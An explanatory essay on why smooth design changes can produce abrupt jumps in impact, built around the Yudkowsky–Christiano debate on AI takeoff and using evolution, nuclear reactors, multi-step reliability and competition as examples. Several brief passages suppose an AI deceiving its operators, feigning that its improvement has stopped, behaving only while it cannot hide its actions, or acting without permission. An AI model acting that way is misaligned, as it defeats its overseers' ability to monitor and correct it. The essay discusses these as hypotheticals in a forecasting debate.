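# Why small, continuous changes in design can cause large jumps in fitness and real-world impact

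## What does it mean for a design to change smoothly while its effects jump?

A small change in something's design can make a large difference to what it does. A few genetic changes can separate animals that live very differently, and a slightly altered machine can work where its predecessor failed. The idea has also been part of a dispute about artificial intelligence since 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that gradual technical progress in AI need not have gradual effects, and points to the short evolutionary distance between apes and humans. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, expects weaker but still useful systems to come first, so that the world changes gradually. People in this dispute often apply words like "continuous", "sudden" and "fast" to different things.

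### Designs, outcomes and the map between them

A walker wants to use a plank to cross a stream three metres wide. The plank's possible lengths form a small *design space*, the set of possible designs arranged so that similar ones lie close together. The *outcome space* is the set of results that designs can have, which here means what the plank lets the walker do. The *design-to-outcome map* assigns each design the result it produces in a given environment.

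A walker crossing a three-metre-wide stream gets wet with a plank of 1.5 or 2.9 metres but stays dry with one of 3.1 metres. A 5-metre plank keeps the walker just as dry but is heavier to carry. Nearly all the difference in outcome comes from a few centimetres around three metres, which makes that length a *threshold*, a value at which a small change alters the outcome greatly. The threshold depends on the stream as much as on the plank, since a narrower stream would move it. Across a hundred streams of different widths, the number each plank could span would rise gradually with its length, with no threshold.

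Genomes, brains and AI systems can be described in the same way, but they vary along far more dimensions than length. In biology the outcome of interest is usually *fitness*, an organism's expected reproductive success in a given environment. *Studies of the Behavioral Sequences*, a paper on animal movement, ties fitness to offspring that enter the population's flow of genes. Fitness differs from intelligence and from power over other species, so an insect with little intelligence can have high fitness if many of its young survive. For AI the outcome of interest is *impact*, the size of a design's effect on the world, measured by a stated quantity such as economic output or the number of problems solved.

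*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Some writers use a stricter definition. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress Scott Alexander described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, requires AGI to perform roughly all cognitive tasks at the level of a human professional.

*Takeoff* can mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which AI transforms the economy. Davidson measures ability, using the time from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years. His measure depends on what AI is able to do, whether or not any firm uses it. Christiano measures economic growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that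 world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (The doubling time was then about 25 years.) If regulators kept capable AI off the market, takeoff in ability could finish before economic takeoff began, so people who discuss takeoff need to say which one they mean.

### Breaks, cliffs and gaps in the record

A function is continuous at a point if you can keep its output as close as you like to its value there by keeping the input close enough to that point. The Heaviside step function, which equals 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, is not continuous at zero. Two inputs on opposite sides of zero give outputs that differ by 1, no matter how close together the inputs are.

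Jan Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) contrasts this step with a cliff that looks the same from far away but is a continuous slope up close. On the slope, smaller steps along the ground do produce smaller changes in height. The difference matters to Kulveit because a slope has intermediate points. If AI ability rises along a slope, at some point there will be systems that try to deceive their operators but do it badly. Researchers can study those systems, which they couldn't do if ability jumped past that stage.

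The strict mathematical definition of continuity is little help outside mathematics. DNA changes by whole letters and data centres grow by whole chips, so neither changes continuously in the strict sense. Yet Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that a continuous function can model even a "discontinuous" takeoff. In practice, people call a design change smooth when each step is small compared with the total change in the design, and they say the outcome jumps when one of these small steps produces a large share of the total change in outcome.

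Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump when people check it only occasionally. The research institute Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. These gains took about 33 and 29 months respectively, so in both cases the horizon doubled about every six months. Epoch found both gains consistent with the longer-term trend.

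Frequent observation has the reverse effect and can make progress seem slow. GPT-4 stood first on Epoch's composite index of language-model ability for about a year, while the models that have led since then stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* says progress had come to feel slow partly because releases were frequent and each step was smaller. That feeling mostly reflects how often models are released and is poor evidence of how fast they are improving.

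The shape of a trend also depends on the unit of measurement. After the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose linearly, by 14 points a year. Time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work, grow exponentially. Because the units differ, these trends don't establish that AI progress itself is linear or exponential. Even a change of pace depends on the unit. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October.

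How abrupt a change looks also depends on the graph's horizontal axis. Kulveit notes that the advance of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, looks much less abrupt when plotted against the effort spent on learning than against time.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wanted a measure that would work for ships, explosives and chess programs alike. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* a *discontinuity* is an advance that pushes some metric well above what past progress would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress it equals. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation. For a trend that has been rising in a straight line:

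size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of at least 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. Because this method subtracts the elapsed time, a century's worth of progress that arrives all at once after a century of stagnation counts as a discontinuity of zero years.

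The measure does not distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but continuous rise. It gives 95 years whether those 200 units arrived in one afternoon or at a steady 40 units a year since the last reading.

The number of years a jump represents also depends on the assumed earlier trend. If the metric had been growing by a third of a per cent a year (initially the same 2 units) instead of by a fixed amount, the jump from 600 to 800 would equal about 81 years of progress. In real cases, the estimates can differ much more. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, using the size of British warships as a proxy for ships in general. But the warships' growth had followed a steeper curve, a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the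 late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

AI Impacts leaves out metrics that merely go from zero to one. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters rose from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. Every metric that starts at zero begins this way, so we would learn little about how technology advances by counting these jumps.

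The exclusion could hide something in the case of AGI, which might be the first thing to register on some metric that matters. AI Impacts answers that if the new metric mattered, some older and broader one, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. That seems right for most inventions, so when someone reports a first, it is useful to ask which older metric it changed.

### From design to effect, stage by stage

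At least two stages separate a design from its effect on the world. A design has certain abilities, which allow some level of performance on a task, and that performance has some effect. Biologists describe a similar chain. Matthews (2023) connects genotype (an organism's genes) to fitness through phenotype (its body and behaviour) and performance, such as its top running speed or the share of prey it catches. *Body Design or Behavior?*, a study of gulls feeding on brine shrimp, defines performance as any quantitative measure of how well an organism does an ecologically relevant task that is vital for its fitness.

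Each link in the chain has its own map, and a feature of one may not appear in the next. Some pupfish live by biting scales off other fish. *Multiple performance peaks for scale-biting in an adaptive radiation of pupfishes* measured how well hybrid fish bit in the laboratory and found two peaks, each a combination of jaw and movement that worked better than anything in between. Only one of them matched a peak in fitness. In enclosures in the fishes' own lakes, the hybrids that most resembled the scale-eater grew and survived worst. The paper notes that the enclosures may have lacked hybrids with the right combination of traits, so a second matching peak could have been missed. Still, the biting data alone would have suggested a second fitness peak among the scale-eaters, whereas the second peak found in the field experiments belonged to fish built for eating molluscs.

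In early aircraft, the jump appeared partway along the chain. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged a few years later. Planes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years, but this didn't change how quickly anyone could cross the Atlantic, because a non-stop crossing needs a range of some 1,600 miles. In 1919 a modified bomber had that range and made the trip about four times as fast as the record liner. Grace interprets this as years of steady gains in speed reaching the transatlantic record all at once, when the range sufficed. The flight was more than a first, because it broke a record that ships had been setting for decades.

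A jump can also appear at an early stage and disappear at a later one. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Makers stuck at 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach 500. If they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but value for money would barely change.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their debate, Yudkowsky says that smooth conversions of input to output are not usually conversions from "technology->cognition->impact". He grants that some step in any process is continuous on some level. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, he points out, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost did. His AI example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version led up to the second, but only the second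 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, and in 2021 he thought that neither had yet had much effect outside the laboratory. So "AlphaFold improved gradually" might be true of the design, false of its use by biologists, and irrelevant to public health. A claim that progress is continuous is therefore vague unless it includes the stage and the metric.

### A steady rate and a sudden year

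Alexander made up an example that puts these pieces together. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, an AI has an "effective IQ" that starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. His own figures are rounded; exact tripling gives these:

| Year | Effective IQ | Gain in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
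| 3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 48.6 |
| 7 | 218.7 | 145.8 |

The growth rate never changes, so the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Alexander supposes that the improvement in the early years earns a paper in a third-tier journal, while the improvement in the seventh year transforms society because the AI goes from below almost everyone to above everyone. About 95% of people score between 70 and 130 on an IQ test, and at this rate the AI goes from 70 to 130 in under seven months.

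The upheaval is sudden because of where the human range lies and how narrow it is compared with one year's growth. If the same AI improved by 10% a year, it would take six and a half years to get from 70 to 130, and people would have time to watch it pass them. The large number at the bottom of the last column does not by itself explain the upheaval. In any series that triples every year, the latest year accounts for two thirds of all the gain so far, and this was just as true in year 3, when nobody noticed.

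Alexander's example illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it, because he chose the rate and assumed that nearly all the social effect would come once AI reached the human range. An IQ score also measures where someone stands relative to other people, so it is unclear what it would mean for one machine to have three times the IQ of another. We would need evidence from real AI to know whether it has a steadily changing underlying quantity of this kind and whether its effects are concentrated in the same way.

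### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

The growth in Alexander's table is continuous, but it would be alarming to live through. Suppose a legislature notices the machine in year 5, when it stands at 24, and needs two years to pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, the machine stands at 219. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest. Every point on it is only slightly above or below its neighbours, but you still would not want to ski down it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA accordingly lists speed and continuity as separate factors in any takeoff.

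The older habit of calling a continuous AI takeoff "slow" confuses continuity with speed. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout, whereas in an abrupt takeoff nobody seriously uses it for that until near the end.

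A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* saw no practical difference between a jump and an AI that improves continuously from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thinks there is a difference, because developers control how long they train a system. If it improves continuously, they can slow down or stop partway, provided their oversight is quick enough for them to notice how capable it has become. Another commenter doubted that they would notice, since a system with something to gain could pretend to have stopped improving at about human level.

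## What exactly is the argument, and how strong a conclusion does it support?

Yudkowsky's argument grew out of a debate about companies and tools. In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked blog readers to imagine a firm whose tools improve one another so quickly that it could take over most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange that followed. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

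Yudkowsky's counterexample was the human brain. He wrote a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched life on Earth up to the first humans but have never seen intelligence at work. The Skeptic points out that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these new hominids, so if hominids can build on each other's ideas, chimpanzees will do it "95% as well". The Believer expects chimpanzees to fall far behind but can't say exactly why. Perhaps learning in childhood compounds, perhaps one missing part makes all the difference, or perhaps hominids have started down a steep slope of successive changes.

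Hanson did not deny that humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees. He replied that species can't exchange useful genes, whereas people copy each other's inventions, and he asked why one AI's discoveries would not also spread to other AIs. This challenges the idea that a single project would outrun everyone else. AI could still improve abruptly, even if every laboratory had the improvement within a week.

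### From a light suggestion to a strong hint

In 2008 Yudkowsky made only modest claims for the comparison between humans and apes. He described the human case as a cascade of improvements, and admitted that it was a sample of one from a process very unlike human engineering. His post *Hard Takeoff* calls the gap between chimpanzees and humans "only a light suggestion" that general intelligence has a critical threshold. He noted that a few million years leave time for many adaptations. He also thought the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case he would not expect the same jump in AI. He allowed that the whole comparison might not apply to AI.

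In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used human evolution to address a different question: how much extra ability evolution produced for its effort. He noted that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that further gains had not become exponentially harder, though he called this version of the reasoning "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence that progress need not stall near the human level, which could be true even if ability rose smoothly. In *New report*, his outline of the paper, he also asks how much of the human lead comes from individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain. The larger the one-time gain, the less we can infer from the human lead about what further improvements would bring.

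Yudkowsky was much more confident by September 2021, when he commented on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He wrote that in some parts of design space "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". He now thought human evolution either showed or very strongly hinted that one change could open up a wide range of domains. As evidence from the intervening years, he cited the AI systems AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, which he thought had all arrived more abruptly than people who thought like Hanson expected.

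### The argument in four steps

The 2021 version comes down to this:

1. Humans arose from an ape-like ancestor through relatively few genetic changes.
2. Those changes opened many domains at once, including domains that had played no part in human evolution.
3. So the space of possible minds contains places where a small change in design brings a large gain in ability.
4. So AI development may reach such a place.

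In step 1, "few" means few compared with what humans and chimpanzees still share. Yudkowsky reasons that natural selection adds genes slowly, so most of what makes a human brain work must already have existed in the common ancestor. That is plausible, but the 95% figure is a poor measure of how much already existed, because it counts DNA rather than working parts. Changing 5% of the letters in a book, spread evenly, would alter nearly every sentence.

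Most of the support for the conclusion comes from step 2. Natural selection favoured hominids who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other. Their descendants used much the same brains to master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, although natural selection had never favoured skill at designing reactors. Humans can't have evolved separate adaptations for each of these subjects, so at least some of the changes must have been useful across a very wide range of problems.

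The "at once" part of the claim is less well supported. About seven million years of intermediate steps lie between chimpanzees and humans. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this with the 500 million years since the Cambrian period and calculates that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year, though he calls the comparison forced. The reactors also came long after the brains, once people had writing and science. Yudkowsky agrees that writing and science needed no new genes. So the genetic changes made a large impact possible, but most of it came later, through developments such as these.

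Step 3 follows from the first two, since one real example is enough to prove that something exists. Step 4 is also sound if "may" has its ordinary meaning. AI developers start from different designs and change them in different ways, so they might reach the same abilities more gradually. Yudkowsky grants this, and thinks that gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments, is somewhat more gradual than evolution because it produced systems like GPT-3 that covered a wide range of tasks without much depth. Christiano objects that AI developers select for usefulness, whereas evolution did not. Yudkowsky concedes that generality should rise along a somewhat different curve when people aim for it.

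### Why 95% of the technology need not bring 10% of the impact

In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly objected to an inference he found throughout Christiano's essay. Christiano argues that an incredibly intelligent AI will probably be preceded by a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepts that the slightly worse AI will exist in some sense, but denies that its impact must be nearly as large. He thinks the essay relies on an intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nowhere near 10% of the human impact.

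One of his reasons is that the gains from insights do not simply add up. Suppose an AI depends on twenty insights and its precursor has nineteen of them. If every insight adds the same amount, the precursor performs at 95% of the final level. If every insight doubles performance, the precursor reaches 50%. If the system needs all twenty to work, the precursor achieves nothing. The precursor falls below 10% only if the last insight multiplies performance more than tenfold. Some insights do this and most do not, so we can't infer from the general point which kind AI still needs.

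Another reason is that the environment also has thresholds, such as legal approval. Suppose a regulator allows driverless cars only if they have fewer accidents than human drivers. A car that just misses the standard earns nothing, while a marginally safer one can be sold everywhere. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that a car that could handle 99% of road situations had almost no economic value, though it would be valuable in a new city built only for such cars, if anyone were allowed to build one. He also gives the example of an AI that has reason to behave if it can hide 95% of its actions from its operators, but no longer has that reason if it can hide all of them.

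However, approval rules hold back strong systems as well as weak ones, so they do not produce a jump on their own. A jump also requires Yudkowsky's assumption that a sufficiently capable AI could act without permission. Christiano replied that rapid growth would not start in housing and medicine, Yudkowsky's favourite examples of regulated industries. He expected it to start in factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. If weaker AI can earn large sums there, regulation will not keep its impact near zero.

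Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that an AI's improvements can help it improve further. An AI slightly better at AI research could end up far ahead as its gains compound, much as a nuclear pile just above its critical point behaves very differently from one just below it. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the mediocre stage might last a month or even an hour. Astral Codex Ten doubts the nuclear comparison because an AI has no equivalent of neutron decay. Any AI that can consistently improve its own intelligence is then already "critical" in some sense, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. The human case does little to settle this, because our ancestors couldn't redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *Hard Takeoff*, where he described human intelligence as a break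 with the past that happened without such self-improvement.

Together these reasons show that the 95% inference is invalid. Yudkowsky describes his scenarios as possible cases in which the premise is true and the conclusion false, which is enough to show invalidity. The conclusion could still be true, though, and Christiano doesn't rely on this inference. When Yudkowsky put a similar version to him, with 90% of the technology, Christiano said he had no strong view about it. He claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same things as a world-ending AI, so if one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month.

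Yudkowsky measures how close a precursor is by its ingredients, while Christiano measures it by its performance. A machine with 95% of the ingredients may not work at all, but one with 95% of the performance will often have much of the impact. They disagree about whether AI will spend years at middling levels of performance or pass through them in days.

Engelbart's team illustrates another gap in the argument. In 1968 it had working versions of much of what later made personal computers useful, but only a tiny part of their eventual impact. The rest came over decades, as many people made computers cheaper, easier to use and more common, rather than from one missing piece. So a precursor that has most of the technology and hardly any of the impact can still be followed by a long, gradual rise in impact.

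### Bitcoin, Amazon and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky challenged his opponents to find precursors for several famous successes. For Bitcoin, he asked for a paper that contained all but one of its inventor's ideas and led, a year earlier, to a currency with 10% as many transactions. This measures design by the number of shared ideas and outcome by the number of transactions. Nobody has produced such a currency. Bitcoin's founding paper of 2008 cites b-money, a proposal for electronic money without a central issuer, but b-money never went into use. E-gold, a gold-backed digital currency, was a weaker product that had some impact, attracting many users before it ran into legal trouble. Its purpose was similar to Bitcoin's, but its design was very different because a company ran it.

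Yudkowsky is right that having most of Bitcoin's ideas brought almost none of its success. But Bitcoin itself had very little success in 2009, when it already had all of its ideas. It had so few transactions in its first year that a tenth of them would have been hardly any. Astral Codex Ten describes cryptocurrency as small and hard to use in 2010 and as the next big thing by 2020. The last idea made a new kind of money possible, and the impact of that money then grew over a decade.

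Yudkowsky asked for an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's present market value. Amazon did have precursors, such as Book Stacks Unlimited, which sold books online before Amazon opened in 1995. But market value is a poor measure here because it depends on how a company fares against its rivals, and Amazon took customers from the firms it is being compared with. In 2008 Hanson listed several things that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, including past wins that make further wins easier and customers who prefer whatever other customers use. With enough of these advantages, a slightly better shop can take most of a market while online shopping as a whole grows steadily. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their crowning technology. The Amazon case is therefore better evidence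 about which AI company might win than about whether the world would see powerful AI coming.

The Wright Flyer looks like the best of the three examples. Yudkowsky says that the brothers' earlier prototypes were not machines that flew "but 80% slower". That is correct if the outcome is controlled, powered flight, since adding an engine to a well-designed glider turned failure into success. If the outcome is time in the air, the Flyer had precursors. A reader's comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later round of the 2021 debate, describes how the brothers learned to fly by tethering an engineless craft to the ground like a kite. If the outcome is effect on the world, the 1903 Flyer itself had almost none. Christiano thinks that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that this is also why so few people were working on them. The first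 non-stop Atlantic crossing took another sixteen years of progress after the first flight.

All three cases count against the 95% inference, but none shows a small change in design immediately followed by a large change in the world. Yudkowsky also chose the cases himself, and said he had trouble thinking of a clear case in which the inference holds. There are many among mature products. For example, last year's car or processor has nearly all the technology of this year's and is nearly as useful. No list of examples can show whether AI is more like a new processor or the first aeroplane.

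### Possible, common or likely

The four steps establish that jumps are possible, which Christiano never denied. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

They do not establish that jumps are common. One case can't show how often jumps happen, and this case is biased because only a species that has made such a leap can discuss it. We would find one in our own past even if such leaps were extremely rare. Other steps in primate evolution suggest that they are rare. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase was followed by mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky can accept this, since his forecast needs just one very large jump.

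Showing that jumps are common requires counting them across many technologies. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* tried this informally with 50 technologies and judged that 12, or 24%, had plausibly had a big discontinuity. Several entries are doubtful. One reply points out that computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after 1959, when the type of transistor on the list appeared. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the conversation, nevertheless accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history.

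But another commenter observed that a jump at some point in the history of AI need not be a jump at AGI. That history already covers seven decades, and the jump could fall in any of them. Shah thought that facts specific to AI lowered the chance of a jump at AGI to well below 5%, before allowing for errors in his own reasoning. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought that the general rate of jumps in technology was irrelevant, because human intelligence has already taken over the world once. He said that a customer in a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. His answer assumes that AGI will resemble human minds in whatever way caused the human leap. Shah doubted that, and asked why AGI would not be ordinary AI on a larger scale.

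Concluding that a jump at AGI is likely requires showing that AI developers are approaching a point where small design changes produce large gains, that they will pass through it in much less time than society needs to react, and that weaker AI will not have transformed the economy first. Alexander thinks this calls for positive evidence. He compares it to travelling a thousand miles along a gentle slope, where predicting a huge cliff just out of sight is a bolder guess than predicting more of the same slope. Yudkowsky objects that this treats smoothness as the default without justification. Christiano's forecast about world output also depends on specific assumptions, such as AI that is general enough to double the economy in four years but can't yet build something far more powerful. The objection is fair, but both forecasts still need support.

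We can use probability theory to estimate roughly how much the human case adds to the argument. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that intelligence has a steep threshold which AI will also meet, and suppose such a threshold would have made the human leap certain. If the leap had a 50% chance of happening without a threshold, perhaps because evolution was not selecting for technology, then learning about the leap raises their estimate from 20% to 33%. If it had only a 10% chance without one, their estimate rises to 71%. Christiano argues in his essay that the more plausible his own explanation of the leap was beforehand, the less we can learn about intelligence from the leap. Yudkowsky replies that we should often assign little prior probability to theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have.

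## How can a smooth cause have an abrupt effect?

Knowing what could produce a steep threshold in intelligence makes it easier to judge whether one exists. Several ordinary processes turn a gradual change in a cause into an abrupt change in an effect, and most take only a line or two of arithmetic to describe. They differ in how sudden the effect really is and in whether anyone could predict it.

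### Self-multiplication

A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. One starting neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + k³ + … neutrons in all. If k is below 1, this sum comes to

total = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At k = 1.001, each generation is only 0.1% larger than the last, but after 10,000 generations the population is about 22,000 times its original size.

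So a pile of uranium at 0.999 and one at 1.001 have completely different futures. For a while, though, it would be hard to tell them apart. These are the total numbers of neutrons so far, counting the first:

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 21.9 million |

After any fixed number of generations, the total is a smooth function of k. The sharp break at k = 1 appears only after the small difference has compounded, which here takes a thousand generations or more.

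How long that is depends on the length of a generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example in which a neutron lasts 60 millionths of a second, so 10,000 generations take 0.6 seconds. With k at 1.012, power would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁷ in one second. Power could not actually grow that much, because the fuel would melt or fly apart first. The formula leaves out such limits.

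It also leaves out that about 0.7% of the neutrons are delayed. They come from the decay of the fragments, with half-lives between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds. If k exceeds 1 by less than 0.7%, the reaction can't keep going without these delayed neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

That delay made the first nuclear reactor controllable. Enrico Fermi's team built it from graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how, on 2 December, the physicist George Weil pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and the count kept rising until Fermi ended the test 28 minutes later. According to Yudkowsky, k was 1.0006 and the count doubled every two minutes. At that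 rate, it doubled 14 times during the test and grew about 16,000-fold. He calculates that without delayed neutrons, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second, so the 14 doublings would have taken about a second and a half.

Reactors therefore have a second threshold slightly above the first, where the reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons. Sanchez, Grove and Myers (2021), in *Module 10 Reactor Physics*, a Los Alamos training course, compare a k of 1.000 with one of 1.007. The values are close, but the larger one is past the second threshold for uranium-235, where power multiplies within milliseconds or less and operators have no time to react. Just past the first threshold, power rises much more slowly. The Chicago pile's highest output on its first day was half a watt. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth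 Report)*, a rod one centimetre beyond the critical position made the pile's reaction double about every four hours.

A reaction above the threshold does not always run away, either. In some reactors, the metal expands as it warms and lets more neutrons escape, which lowers k. Sanchez and colleagues calculate that a slow rise in power in Flattop, a small test reactor, would stop by itself after the reactor warmed by 33 degrees.

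Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the return on thinking that an AI puts back into improving AI. If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress dies out. If it is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. If it is well above 1 and the generations are short, a single system could improve explosively. He says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the same arithmetic applies to anything that multiplies itself, including skills that people teach one another, and the delay between generations matters as well. A generation lasts years if an AI needs a new chip factory for its next improvement, but could last hours if it only needs to rewrite some software. AI could therefore be past the threshold for self-improvement and still improve slowly if its generations are long.

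### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
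| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The last column gives the number of steps as ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive for language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They point out that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a one-step test, but it makes the feasible tasks ten times longer.

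The error rate fell tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. For reliable systems, the feasible length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The feasible length therefore rises very steeply as reliability approaches 100%, though it may not rise steeply over time.

Adding steps to a task delays the rise in its success rate without making the rise more sudden. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year. For the chance of finishing a 100-step task to rise from 20% to 80%, the error rate has to fall from 1.6% to 0.22%, a factor of about seven, which takes nearly three years. A 10,000-step task needs the same sevenfold fall, so the rise also takes nearly three years, but it starts more than six years later.

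An AI's chance of finishing a long task could rise quickly if it learned to correct its own mistakes. If an AI that is 99% reliable per step learned to catch and repair nine out of ten errors, its reliability would rise to 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Steady improvement would take several years to produce the same gain.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant during a task and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how well this describes language models. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in over half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken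 69 turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models could see their own earlier errors. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later answers got worse. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem, and the best of them in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Long chains were still hard for leading models in late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether AI can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event triggers the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step scenes as on short ones. When the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, its scores fell much less. So the software around a model can change how well it handles long chains.

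### Competition

When one variant can replace another, a small difference between them can decide the whole outcome. Suppose organisms reproduce asexually, and a new variant leaves 1% more offspring per generation than the ordinary type. The ratio of new to ordinary then grows by 1% every generation:

ratio after t generations = starting ratio × 1.01ᵗ

A variant with a 1% fitness advantage that starts at 0.1% of a large population reaches 99.9% after about 1,400 generations. It takes about 470 generations to reach 10%, then only about 440 more to reach 90%. With a 1% disadvantage instead, it would make up less than a billionth of the population after the same 1,400 generations, so in most real populations it would have vanished.

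The point at which neither variant has an advantage is a threshold, like k = 1. The side a variant starts on determines the outcome, which takes longer to reach when the variant starts closer to the threshold. With an advantage of 0.1%, the same takeover would take nearly 14,000 generations. Even the variant with the 1% advantage would make up less than 0.3% of the population after 100 generations.

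The makeup of the population changes almost completely, but the typical organism at the end leaves only 1% more offspring than the typical organism did at the start. As with Amazon and its rivals, a competitor's share can jump without a similar jump in its abilities.

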